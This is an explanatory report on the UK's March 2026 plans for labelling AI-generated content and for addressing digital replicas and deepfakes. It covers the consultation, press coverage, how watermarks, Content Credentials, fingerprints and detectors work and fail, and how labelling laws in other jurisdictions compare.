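# UK plans for labelling AI-generated content and protecting people from digital replicas (March 2026)

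## What the government announced on 18 March 2026

On 18 March 2026 the UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and made two promises that go beyond copyright. One concerned labels that tell people when AI has made a picture, a song or a video, and the other concerned people whose voice or face somebody copies with AI without their permission. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, set out both promises in a written statement to Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). The 123-page report gives the fuller reasoning. The two documents, called the March statement and the March report below, differ in wording in places. Neither changed the law or included draft legislation.

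### Digital replicas, deepfakes, labels and personality rights

The official definition of a digital replica comes from the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), the consultation paper that began the process. It covers images, videos and audio recordings that use digital technology "to realistically replicate an individual's voice or appearance", whether or not that person consented. This includes the voice on a phone that reads out typed sentences for someone who has lost their speech to illness, if it replicates their old voice. It also includes one of the government's examples, an AI imitation of the actor Stephen Fry's voice that narrated a documentary without his permission.

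A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that people could take for a real record of a person or event. An example would be a faked clip, shared in a parents' chat group, of the head teacher insulting pupils. Officials use "deepfake" and "digital replica" almost interchangeably, but their meanings differ slightly. A faked photograph of a flooded high street is a deepfake but not a digital replica, because it doesn't replicate a person. The younger Harrison Ford in *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny*, another of the government's examples, is a digital replica, though nobody presented it as a real record.

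A label is any notice or embedded signal that shows people or software that AI was used in making something. The Intellectual Property Office gives the example of the "AI info" tag that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, puts on content. Users can click the tag to learn more.

A personality right is a general legal right to control the use of one's name, image, voice or likeness. For example, if a gym used a woman's holiday photograph in an advertisement, she could object because the face is hers, without having to show that the advertisement misled anyone. The UK has no such right, and the law firm Mills & Reeve was still campaigning for one in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026). A digital replica right would be narrower, covering only realistic digital imitations of a person.

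### From the consultation to the report

The consultation ran for ten weeks, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Most of the paper dealt with the use of books, songs, pictures and other protected works to train AI models. The last part covered what the models produce, and five of its questions concerned labels and replicas.

Question 40 asked whether AI outputs should carry a label and, if so, what approach would be proportionate and whether it would take regulation. Question 41 asked how the government could support the development of labelling tools, and question 42 what respondents thought of the European Union's rules, which oblige AI providers to make their outputs detectable as AI-made. On replicas the paper asked for much less. Question 43 asked how far its own proposals on training and transparency would give people enough control over their image and voice, and question 44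 invited "experience or evidence". The Intellectual Property Office stated plainly that it was "not consulting on specific proposals on personality rights". (Anyone who looks up the online version will find the same questions under other numbers: the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* has the three on labels as 45 to 47, and another page of the form has the two on replicas as 48 and 49.)

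The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through its online survey and 1,410 by email. About 80 officials read them all without using AI, according to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). More than 3,000 followed template letters or survey answers that interested organisations had circulated, and most responses came from right holders and the creative industries. The total therefore shows how strongly one part of the economy felt, but it is a poor guide to public opinion. It also overstates how many people addressed labels or replicas, because respondents could skip any question. The March report gives its main findings on these two subjects in words rather than numbers: "relative consensus" in favour of labelling in principle, and "no single view" on what form new protection for voice and image should take.

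The government had said it preferred a new copyright exception that would have let AI developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out. Most respondents rejected the idea, and in March 2026 Kendall told Parliament that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

Copyright and AI had meanwhile become a main point of contention as a data bill went through both Houses, and the government accepted a duty to report on them as a result. Section 136 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the Secretary of State nine months from the day the Act passed to do so. The Act passed on 19 June 2025 (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*), so Kendall published on the last day allowed.

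In late 2025, ministers set up four technical working groups of outside experts, with more than 50 members between them, drawn from music, publishing, film, visual art, video games, research and technology. The group on wider support for creatives met on 24 November, the group on control and technical standards on 25 November, the group on information and transparency on 2 December and the group on licensing on 4 December. None of the groups had labels or replicas as its theme, but labels came up in the discussions, and the group on wider support for creatives took up replicas. Officials also held separate meetings about replicas with bodies that represent creators, right holders and production companies. In her *Statement on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made to Parliament on 15 December, Kendall confirmed that the coming report would cover both labels and replicas.

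### Why a copyright paper dealt with labels and replicas

Neither AI labelling nor protection from digital replicas is mainly about copyright. Labelling lets people know that what they see or hear is AI-generated, whoever owns the work. Digital replicas copy people, while copyright protects works such as photographs. The copyright in a photograph belongs first to the photographer, and the person pictured has no share in it.

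The 2024 paper covered labelling and digital replicas because it examined the whole relationship between AI and the creative industries, divided into what goes into a model and what comes out. The ministerial statement that launched the consultation, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), presented both among "several issues relating to the outputs of generative AI", and described replicas as material that mimics "existing performers".

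The Intellectual Property Office drew a modest link between labelling and copyright. It accepted that labelling bears on many policy questions, but argued that it is particularly valuable where it discloses something relevant to copyright. A listener could decide whether to play a song knowing that AI had made it, and labelling could help to credit the newspapers whose articles an AI summary draws on. The March report also shows a further connection. Since 1988 UK law has given copyright even to works that a computer generates without a human author. The government now proposes to end that protection, while keeping copyright for human work in which AI was a tool. Respondents drew much the same line between wholly AI-generated and AI-assisted content when they discussed labels. If the law changes, a label that makes this distinction could help a buyer work out whether a picture is in copyright.

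Developers can use a singer's recordings, which are protected by copyright, to train AI to clone the singer's voice. The Intellectual Property Office therefore suggested that if owners could keep their works out of training, people might also gain some control over imitations of their voice or appearance. This suggestion was weak because the person being imitated often does not own the recordings. Most respondents to question 43 thought the measures in the paper would not give people enough control.

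The Act did not require the government to address labels or digital replicas. The March report covers them because the consultation did. Section 136 lists five subjects: technical tools for controlling the use of works, the effect of copyright on developers' access to data, disclosure by developers of the works they used, licensing, and enforcement. All five concern the material that goes into AI systems. The government acknowledges at the start of the report that replicas fall outside the duty. It is less clear about labels, which it calls "output transparency" and groups with the themes of the Act, although the disclosure described in section 136 concerns the works developers used.

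Because of this origin, the evidence the government had collected by March 2026 was mostly about the experience of performers and their representatives. The consultation produced little evidence about fraud victims or schoolchildren. The March report sorts the harm from replicas into five kinds: commercial imitation, damage to reputation, deception and manipulation, sexual abuse, and the production of criminal material. The consultation's section on replicas had focused on the first, and the government concedes that it "did not explore" the illegal harms, or the lesser ones that fall short of a crime.

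Ministers' view of the problem had widened since December 2024, when they spoke of actors and singers. In March 2026 the government wrote that "ordinary people are now frequently imitated" in ways that hurt them but often give them no legal remedy. It also wrote of replicas made "at scale" with commercially available tools. The change was probably due in part to reports in January 2026 that people had used Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, to make intimate images of women and children without consent. *AI and copyright* (2026) records that the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened a hearing on 13 January with the affair. Kendall told the peers that the government was having "a genuine reset moment" on copyright. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, connected the Grok affair with a complaint from the working groups that creators had too little protection for "things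 like voice and style", and mentioned personality rights in the same answer.

### What the two documents promise

The March statement lists four areas for the next phase of work. Two relate closely to copyright: a review of the ways creators can control their works online, and a working group on whether the government should help independent and smaller creative organisations to license their content. The other two are labelling AI-generated content and protecting people from digital replicas.

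Kendall promised to set up a taskforce that would "put forward proposals for government on best practice for labelling AI-generated content". An interim report would follow in the autumn. Her reasons were that labels can help consumers understand what they are looking at and may help against disinformation and harmful deepfakes.

She promised a summer consultation on digital replicas and "how we address these harms, while protecting legitimate innovation". The harms are those that can arise when someone copies a person's likeness without permission. The government counts dubbing in an actor's own voice, synthetic voices for disabled people and the de-ageing of film stars among the legitimate uses.

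The March report covers the same subjects at greater length, with six pages on labels and twelve on replicas, and the two documents have to be read together. The taskforce, the summer consultation and the two dates come from the statement. In the report's conclusions, the government says only that it will "work with industry" on good practice in labelling and explore options on replicas. Those options include "a new digital replica or personality right", which the statement does not mention.

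The documents commit the government to a taskforce, an interim report and a consultation, all of which are steps towards a decision. They place no duty on AI companies, platforms or users to label anything, and the phrase "best practice" ordinarily describes what good firms do voluntarily. Kendall did not say who would sit on the taskforce, when it would finish, or whether the government would adopt its proposals. The documents also do not require the maker of a replica to obtain consent, and they create no new right for the person imitated. The government committed only to considering whether such a right "may be appropriate".

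Hogan Lovells, an international law firm, read the documents in the same way. It found that the government said it planned one legislative change, to remove copyright from purely computer-generated works. The firm noted that there were no specific proposals on replicas, but it thought they were a high priority for ministers and expected legislation on them "in the fairly near future". It based that forecast more on the tone of the report than on any commitment in it. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the department that had given the undertakings, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

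### How the press reported the promise on labels

Many people probably saw a stronger version of the announcement. Reuters' *UK to examine labelling AI content among wider copyright reforms* (2026) reported that day that Britain "plans to consider requiring labels on AI-generated content". The technology site Slashdot reproduced the story under the headline "UK Plans To Require Labels On AI-Generated Content", which dropped the word "consider" and so presented a possibility as a decision. *AI copyright opt-out scrapped as UK government seeks more time for reform*, in the Scottish political magazine Holyrood, said the government "could mandate labels".

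The key words in the March statement are "proposals" and "best practice", so the idea of a requirement does not come from there. Reuters' sentence is still partly defensible, because a taskforce on best practice might recommend a legal duty, and neither document rules this out. The Intellectual Property Office had also written in 2024 that regulation "may be needed" to make labelling consistent, and that the government would consider the case for it.

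The March report suggests otherwise, however, most clearly in its passages on related subjects. The government writes that work on best practice for what developers should disclose about their training data "will inform any future potential legislation". It also proposes to keep under review the need to regulate technical tools that let owners control access to their works. Its proposals on labels include neither statement. They mention work with industry, attention to what other countries do and cooperation with international partners. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Copyright and AI*, accordingly placed labels under "further industry engagement". This reading fits the text better than Reuters' does on what the government promised.

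Later exchanges in Parliament confirm this. On 22 May 2026 the junior minister Kanishka Narayan answered a written question about labelling. The answer, Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeats the two commitments almost word for word and does not mention a requirement. In early June a group of MPs signed a motion, published by UK Parliament, that called on the government to legislate for mandatory labels on all online platforms.

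## How AI-generated content is marked, and how the marks are lost

A label is only useful if it reaches the person looking at the content, whether the law requires it or a company adds it by choice. Companies have five main techniques: a visible notice, data attached to the file, a watermark hidden in the content, a fingerprint kept in a database, and software that tests unmarked content for traces of AI. Ordinary handling, such as cropping an image or taking a screenshot, can accidentally defeat several of these.

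### Visible labels

A visible label is one that people can see or hear for themselves, such as a logo in the corner of a video, a line in a caption or a spoken notice before a synthetic voice starts talking. Some labels are part of the picture, like those OpenAI has put on videos from Sora, its video generator. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images*, users can also ask for one on an image in their prompt. Platforms show other labels as tags next to posts.

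A corner logo disappears when someone crops the video to fit a phone screen. The platform's tag is lost when a user downloads the video and sends it to a friend. A label that the maker has to request doesn't help when the maker wants to deceive people.

### Metadata and Content Credentials

Metadata is information in a file that accompanies the picture or sound, like the date and place that a phone records with a photograph. The simplest way to mark AI content is to fill in a metadata field. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, defines a field called Digital Source Type that can be used for this, and Meta's image generator uses it. Many programs can read the field, but anyone can change it, and it doesn't prove who filled it in.

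Content Credentials add a signature and follow an open format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* (2026). Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all help steer the group.

An image generator that supports the format writes a short record of what made the image and when. It computes a hash of the image, a string of characters that would change if even one pixel did, and adds it to the record. It then signs the record with the company's secret key. A program that reads the file later recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the company's public certificate. If both match, the company signed the record and nobody has altered the image since. When someone edits the image in another program that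 supports the format, that program adds its own signed record of the changes, so the file carries its history.

A valid signature identifies who signed the record but doesn't make the record true, because the signer can leave things out. An image can therefore carry both a credential that names a human author and a watermark in its pixels that identifies it as AI-made, and each would pass its own check.

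The bigger practical problem is that metadata is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots among the causes. A screenshot is a new image, so it never had the original's metadata. In the March report, the UK government noted that metadata stating a creator's wishes about AI training has the same weakness and depends on platforms to pass it on. A missing credential is therefore no evidence that a human made something. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds neither a credential nor a watermark.

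### Hidden watermarks in pictures, sound and video

A hidden watermark is in the content itself. For an image, software changes the values of many pixels by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can measure. It makes similarly small changes to the sound in audio and the frames in video. A screenshot copies the pixels, so it usually copies the pattern too. But a watermark can't hold much detail. It can show that a certain company's tools produced an image, while a Content Credential has room for the date, the tool and the edits. OpenAI has used both on its images since May 2026. Its watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed, and OpenAI extended it to audio in July.

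Watermarks can also be lost, though less easily than metadata. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reviewed the main checking tools after the summer of 2026 and warned that heavy compression, filters or edits can stop Google's tool from detecting a watermark. Its journalists saw the tool miss an AI-generated image in a photograph of a screen. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, but in July Reuters found that Meta's checker failed to recognise some of the company's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that a heavy crop could remove the watermark signal.

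Only someone with the right detector can read a watermark, and each company's public tool mostly covers its own products. Google's, which anyone can use through the Gemini chatbot, recognises content from Google. OpenAI's covers images, audio and PDFs processed by its own tools. Meta's covers Meta's generators, and TikTok's covers those of the ByteDance group, such as the editing app CapCut. A journalist with a clip of unknown origin might have to try all four. If none finds a mark, the clip could still come from another company's tool or from one that adds no mark. Many tools add none, as The Next Web pointed out when OpenAI adopted SynthID, and their makers have little incentive to start.

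### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting leaves the file untouched. A company computes a short code from an image, song or video and stores it in a database, along with what it knows about the file's origin. The hash in a Content Credential changes completely if one pixel changes, but a fingerprint stays nearly the same after compression or a small edit. When somebody uploads a copy, a platform can compute its fingerprint and search the database for a close match. Platforms have long used this method to find copies of songs and known abuse images.

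Fingerprinting still works when the metadata is lost, because the record is stored elsewhere. Microsoft researchers proposed in early 2026 that platforms use fingerprints to restore lost Content Credentials. The platform would find the match and re-attach the original record. This account comes from Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles, so it deserves some caution.

The technique works only if somebody has registered the original first, so it does little about content from a model that someone runs on their own computer, which nobody will have registered. Whoever runs the database also decides who may search it, and two different images can occasionally have codes close enough to match.

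### Detectors

Detectors are for content that carries no mark, or whose mark nobody can read. Developers train them on many real and AI-made examples to tell the two apart by statistical traces. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, a product for newsrooms and content moderators, measures these traces in each frame and then gives the video an overall probability of being AI-made, whichever company's model made it. EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demonstration version.

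A detector that does well on clean files can do much worse on the copies that circulate online. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports on a competition on this problem. The organisers call detection "nearly worthless in the real world" if slight damage to an image spoils it. Participants built their detectors, then had 24 hours to run them on unfamiliar images without being told which were fake. The organisers had degraded these images in common and uncommon ways. The competition drew 337 participants and 57 final entries.

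Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many posts if most of those it examines are genuine. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 100,000 of a million posts were AI-made, it would flag 95,000 posts correctly and 9,000 wrongly, so about 9% of its flags would be mistakes. If only 10,000 of the million were AI-made, the same detector would flag 9,500 correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so more than half of its flags would be mistakes.

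These error rates are invented for the example, and some commercial text detectors do better in tests. But on a platform with hundreds of millions of posts a day, many people would still be wrongly accused of passing off AI work as their own, even if the error rate were far below 1%.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The UK government's main test programme in this area is the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which tests detectors. The Home Office runs it with the technology department, the Alan Turing Institute and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that brings in outside expertise on security problems.

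The first round, in 2024, began with two workshops, one on policy and one on technology. Officials then set out the problems they wanted solved at a briefing, described in Accelerated Capability Environment's *Launching the Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2024). Teams from industry, universities, charities and government showed their work on 17 July at the Ministry of Sound, a London nightclub. More than 200 people from across government came, according to the unit's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024).

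The second round, in January 2026, combined benchmark tests with a live, scenario-based event, as CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* outlined. Microsoft hosted the four-day event. It had more than 350 participants, including Interpol and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to The Paypers' *UK government develops deepfake detection evaluation framework*. In February the government announced a permanent framework for testing detectors on the most harmful kinds of deepfake: impersonation, fraud and sexual images made without consent.

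The round has not so far produced public figures on accuracy. The UK government wrote in its account of the framework that the results, "once complete", would set new standards for industry. The Accelerated Capability Environment used its experience of the challenge to create a reusable "gold standard" dataset. The UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public* explains that the unit used the dataset to test detection models, including some for child sexual abuse material, and developed a repeatable test procedure.

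Ministers have also cited the challenge when MPs asked about watermarks. On 12 March 2026 Narayan told an MP that the government was still exploring whether watermarking was feasible. Six days later, on the day of the March report, Narayan answered a question about compulsory watermarking by pointing to the challenge. This was slightly odd, because a benchmark for detectors shows little about whether watermarks survive or whether platforms act on them. In June Narayan named the AI Labelling Taskforce alongside the challenge as a way to explore technical solutions, so the taskforce may address those questions.

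### One video from generator to viewer

Suppose a shopkeeper uses one of Google's AI tools to make a video of a seal in her shop. Google's tools put a SynthID watermark in the frames and usually attach a Content Credential to the file. The video may also have a visible logo in the corner. At this point every mark is intact, and if Google stored a fingerprint of the video, it would match exactly.

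She saves the video to her laptop and opens it in an editing app to trim it, crop it for phones and add music. The crop may remove the logo. If the app supports Content Credentials, it adds a record of her edits; otherwise, it exports a new file with no credential. The video may already have lost its credential when she saved it. In a test by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, an AI-made video lost its metadata when it was saved to a laptop before being uploaded elsewhere. The watermark will probably survive the edits unless she uses heavy filters, but any real footage of the shop that she splices in will have no watermark.

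She then posts the video on a social platform, which compresses it and often discards the metadata. The platform can read the credential first and turn it into its own tag. If the credential is already gone, the platform has to detect the watermark, run a general detector or rely on her to say she used AI. A fingerprint search might still find the original, though the crop makes the match less certain.

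A viewer sees either the platform's tag or no label. A suspicious viewer could download the video and ask Gemini whether it contains a SynthID watermark, but few people will do that for a video of a seal. If the viewer films the screen with another phone and sends the copy to a family chat group, the copy loses the tag and the credential, and may lose the watermark too. A general detector can still examine the copy, but compression and refilming will have blurred the traces it measures.

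### How often platforms show a label

Two audits by Indicator tested how social platforms handle AI-generated content. For the first, in October 2025, Indicator spent three weeks publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool, while Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress.

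The second audit followed in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these rates:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The result for each file depended on how its maker created it, which device they uploaded it from and where they posted it.

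AI marks go unrecognised partly because companies put them in different places. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* traces this to where companies write the Digital Source Type field. Meta writes it in the traditional place for photo metadata, which those three platforms apparently don't check, whereas OpenAI and Google write it inside a Content Credential. Platforms may also read a mark without showing it to users. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

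One strength of the audits is that Indicator made every file itself, so it knew they were all AI-generated. But the test was close to the easiest case, since the generators came from three of the largest AI companies and the platforms had all promised to label AI content. The labelling rate is probably lower for deepfakes made with tools that add no marks. The figures also don't measure the share of all AI content that platforms label, which nobody can calculate without knowing how much there is.

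### Watermarks in text

A watermark for text has to be in the choice of words. Text has no pixels to adjust, and people copy it from one window to another without any file that could hold metadata.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by the computer scientist John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, introduced a method that uses these scores. Before each token, a random number generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The preceding text and a secret key determine the split, so anyone with the key can reproduce it. The model adds a fixed amount to the green tokens' scores and then chooses as usual. After "the weather today was cold and", for instance, "grey" might be green and "overcast" red, which makes "grey" a little more likely.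 The lists change with each token. A reader notices nothing, but over a few hundred words the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

To test a passage, the company recreates the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number of those that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over the γT expected by chance. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of the random variation in g. A z of 4 means the surplus is four times the standard deviation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 4 as their threshold, at which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would trigger a false alarm.

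In a 200-word passage, counting each word as one token and with half the vocabulary on the green list, chance would give an average of 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the passage has 130 green words, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2, and the test detects the watermark.

If someone then replaces half the words, the 100 original words that remain include about 65 green ones, and the 100 new words include about 50 by chance. With about 115 green words in total, z falls to about 2.1, and the test no longer detects the watermark. The company could lower its threshold to 2.1, but the test would then wrongly flag about 1 in 60 human-written texts.

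The loss can be larger than this. When the green list depends on the preceding word, replacing a word also scrambles the test for the original word after it. If the replacements fall at random, only about a quarter of the words are both unchanged and preceded by an unchanged word, so g drops to about 108 and z to about 1. A scheme with one fixed green list avoids this problem but is easier for outsiders to reverse-engineer, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes.

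Length matters as much as editing. An untouched passage of 50 words with the same 65% share of green words also has a z of only about 2.1. A long text can make up for heavy editing: with 57.5% green words, as in the half-replaced passage, z reaches 4 at about 710 words. Tests of paraphrased text are consistent with these calculations. According to Adobe's *The AI watermark paradox*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues later found that their watermark could survive rewording by people or machines, but that detecting it confidently sometimes took considerably more text.

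Some companies now use methods that leave the model's probabilities unchanged. A model normally uses a random number to choose between words such as "grey" and "overcast". In SynthID-Text, the text version of Google's watermark, the key replaces part of this randomness. The model draws several candidate tokens, each is assigned a number based on the key and the preceding words, and a knockout tournament that favours higher numbers selects one. The detector later recomputes the numbers and checks whether their average is unusually high. Google has used this method in Gemini since 2024. In August 2026, as EU rules on machine-readable marks took effect, Anthropic announced a version for new Claude models that applies worldwide.

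None of these methods can do much where the model has little choice of next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", which only "Mathematica" can follow. Computer code often leaves this little choice throughout. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely available models. On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random starting point did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three points and had too small an effect on the other to measure, while the detector did hardly better than chance.

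A text watermark also can't separate wholly AI-generated content from AI-assisted content, a distinction many respondents to the UK consultation wanted. Anthropic says its mark shows only that Claude was probably involved. If a novelist asks Claude to correct the punctuation in a chapter, there may be too few changes for the watermark to be detected. If she asks for a French translation, Claude chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark even though the story is entirely hers.

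Few outsiders can check any of this. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, found in November that most people still had no way to test a text for Claude's mark. Outsiders can sometimes find out whether a model uses a green list at all. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test in which the model has to choose a word from a fixed set after sentences that the tester controls. The tester then checks whether the model's preferences shift with the preceding words in a way that randomly reshuffling the results wouldn't reproduce. But the test doesn't work if the model gives one word nearly all the probability, and some natural preferences look exactly like a watermark.

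### OpenAI's evidence to the consultation

OpenAI told the UK consultation that it had developed labelling methods for images, audio and video but had "not found a solution that works for text". It said it knew of no accurate method that people couldn't circumvent, for example by having another AI model reword the text. The UK government quoted this in the March report.

OpenAI began watermarking text on 5 October 2026. Its method, textGrain, is used for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and software developers worldwide can choose to use a version of it. ChatGPT's answers to people in the UK therefore carry no text watermark by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the watermark detector, because OpenAI was worried that it would miss watermarks or raise false alarms.

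Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported OpenAI's own test figures. The detector was set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. It caught about 80% of watermarked psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those twice as long. The rates for mathematics were substantially lower. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

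Other methods may cope better. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that when a text's wording is fairly predictable, textGrain needs more of its marked words to survive editing than some rival schemes do to remain detectable. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, reports that the company's new watermark was detectable in 91% to 95% of 256-token passages, with a false-alarm target of 0.1%. It did better than textGrain and SynthID-Text when Mistral compared them under similar conditions. The figures are for unedited text.

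*ByteMark* (2026) reports more encouraging results for edited text than OpenAI did. Its tests deleted 15% of the words at random or inserted the same proportion of random tokens. For four of the five watermarks, including SynthID-Text and the green list, a marked text still scored higher than a human one in over 95% of random pairings. This result and OpenAI's 17% can both be right, because editing can lower the scores of nearly all marked texts so that they stay above most human texts but fall below the threshold a company sets to avoid false alarms.

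OpenAI's statement is now only partly true. Several methods can identify a few hundred words of unedited prose with reasonable accuracy, so it is no longer the case that nothing works for text. The point about circumvention still holds, and probably always will. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) cites a proof that no strong watermark can withstand unlimited rewriting. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". If the taskforce recommended such marks, they could help identify long passages copied unchanged from a participating company's system, but they would do little against someone willing to have the text reworded.

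## Which content would carry a label, and whose duty it would be

UK law doesn't require anyone to label AI-generated content. Before the AI Labelling Taskforce can recommend good practice, it has to settle which content needs a label, in which media, who adds it, what it looks like, what is exempt and who checks. The EU, California, China and South Korea have answered these questions differently in their laws. Respondents to the UK consultation largely agreed about content made entirely by AI, but agreed much less about everything else.

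### Wholly AI-generated and AI-assisted content

The UK government says the "vast majority" of respondents who answered the questions on labels wanted them on wholly AI-generated content. They thought labels would reduce the risks from deepfakes and misinformation, build trust in AI and help people judge what they see.

Respondents disagreed about labelling AI-assisted content. A few wanted a label on anything with an element of generative AI, while others wanted the rules for assisted work to be flexible or optional. Adobe, which makes the photo editor Photoshop, said that wholly AI-generated content "warrants automatic labelling". For edited work, it thought software companies should only have to give users a way to add a label themselves. Adobe argued that an automatic label on every edited picture could confuse viewers and devalue the creator's work by implying that AI had made all of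 it. Other makers of creative software agreed.

The Association of Photographers wanted labels only on machine-generated pictures. It argued that a photograph is still a person's expressive work even after they edit it with AI. It also warned that some tools and contract terms don't make this distinction. A wedding photographer who uses AI to clean up a dark corner of the church could have the picture labelled as AI-made and lose work as a result.

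The Creators Rights Alliance said that "all work should be labelled" so that audiences and businesses can tell human work from AI work. It wanted AI developers to add metadata and watermarks automatically when their systems create something. Pact, which represents film and television producers, wanted labels only where there is "a tangible risk of harm". Its members use AI to change background colours or alter an actor's appearance, and it said labelling such content as AI-generated would be impractical.

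Pact's test can give the opposite answer to a test based on how much of the work AI did. If somebody used AI to change "won't" to "will" in a genuine recording of a minister's speech, almost all of the recording would still be authentic. It would therefore look like AI-assisted content, and if labelling such content were optional, its maker could leave it unlabelled. A video of a dancing teapot made entirely by AI would need a label, even though it would not mislead anyone.

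The EU uses both tests, in two separate duties. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark the systems' output. Article 50(4) requires people and organisations that use such systems professionally to visibly label deepfakes and some text.

The EU's marking duty applies to AI-assisted content as well as wholly AI-generated content, unless the AI did only "standard editing" or didn't substantially alter what the user put in. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an edit is not exempt if it changes the meaning, style or intent. Replacing a face or summarising an article therefore requires a mark, while fixing red-eye, removing dust spots and correcting grammar do not. Translation is also exempt, so EU law doesn't require a mark on a novel that Claude has translated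 into French, even though the translation would contain Claude's watermark.

The labelling duty in the EU's AI Act depends on whether the content could mislead. To count as a deepfake, an image, recording or video must resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can qualify, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. It doesn't matter whether the maker meant to deceive anyone. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

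The exemption for editing partly meets the photographers' concern, but it may be hard to apply automatically. Software can detect whether someone used a tool for removing dust or one for deleting people, but it can't easily distinguish deleting a passer-by on a beach from deleting a president at a summit. Only the second clearly changes the picture's meaning. A cautious company may label both pictures, which is the over-labelling that some members of the UK's technical working groups warned about.

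In the other three regimes, labelling depends less on how much of the work a human did. California's rules apply to content that a company's system created or altered. South Korea requires companies to tell users when content is wholly or partly AI-generated. China's rules cover generated content in general, and require stricter labelling where it might confuse the public or lead people to misidentify what they see.

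### Text, pictures and sound

The EU's marking duty covers text, images, audio and video, but the European Commission excludes computer code, very short text such as picture captions, and messages that only machines read. Excluding code probably makes little difference, because text watermarks work poorly on code.

California's disclosure duties apply only to images, video and audio, not text, according to the National Law Review. If a company's chatbot writes a fake restaurant review, the company has to mark it under EU law but not under Californian law. China's rules include text and virtual scenes. South Korea's stricter rule applies to images, audio and video that are hard to tell from reality.

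Even the EU requires visible labels on text only when somebody publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Such text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A local newspaper could therefore print an AI-drafted report on a council meeting without a label, as long as an editor checked it and the paper took responsibility for it. The company whose system wrote the draft would still have to mark it.

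Many UK respondents also wanted the rules to take account of the medium and what the technology can do. A UK code that covered images, audio and video first would follow California and avoid relying on text marks that don't survive rewording.

### Who has to act

The UK respondents disagreed about who should label AI content. The Creators Rights Alliance wanted AI developers to do it, while Adobe wanted users to decide about labelling their own edits. Some others wanted legislation only for particular places where people post AI content, such as social media and news sites.

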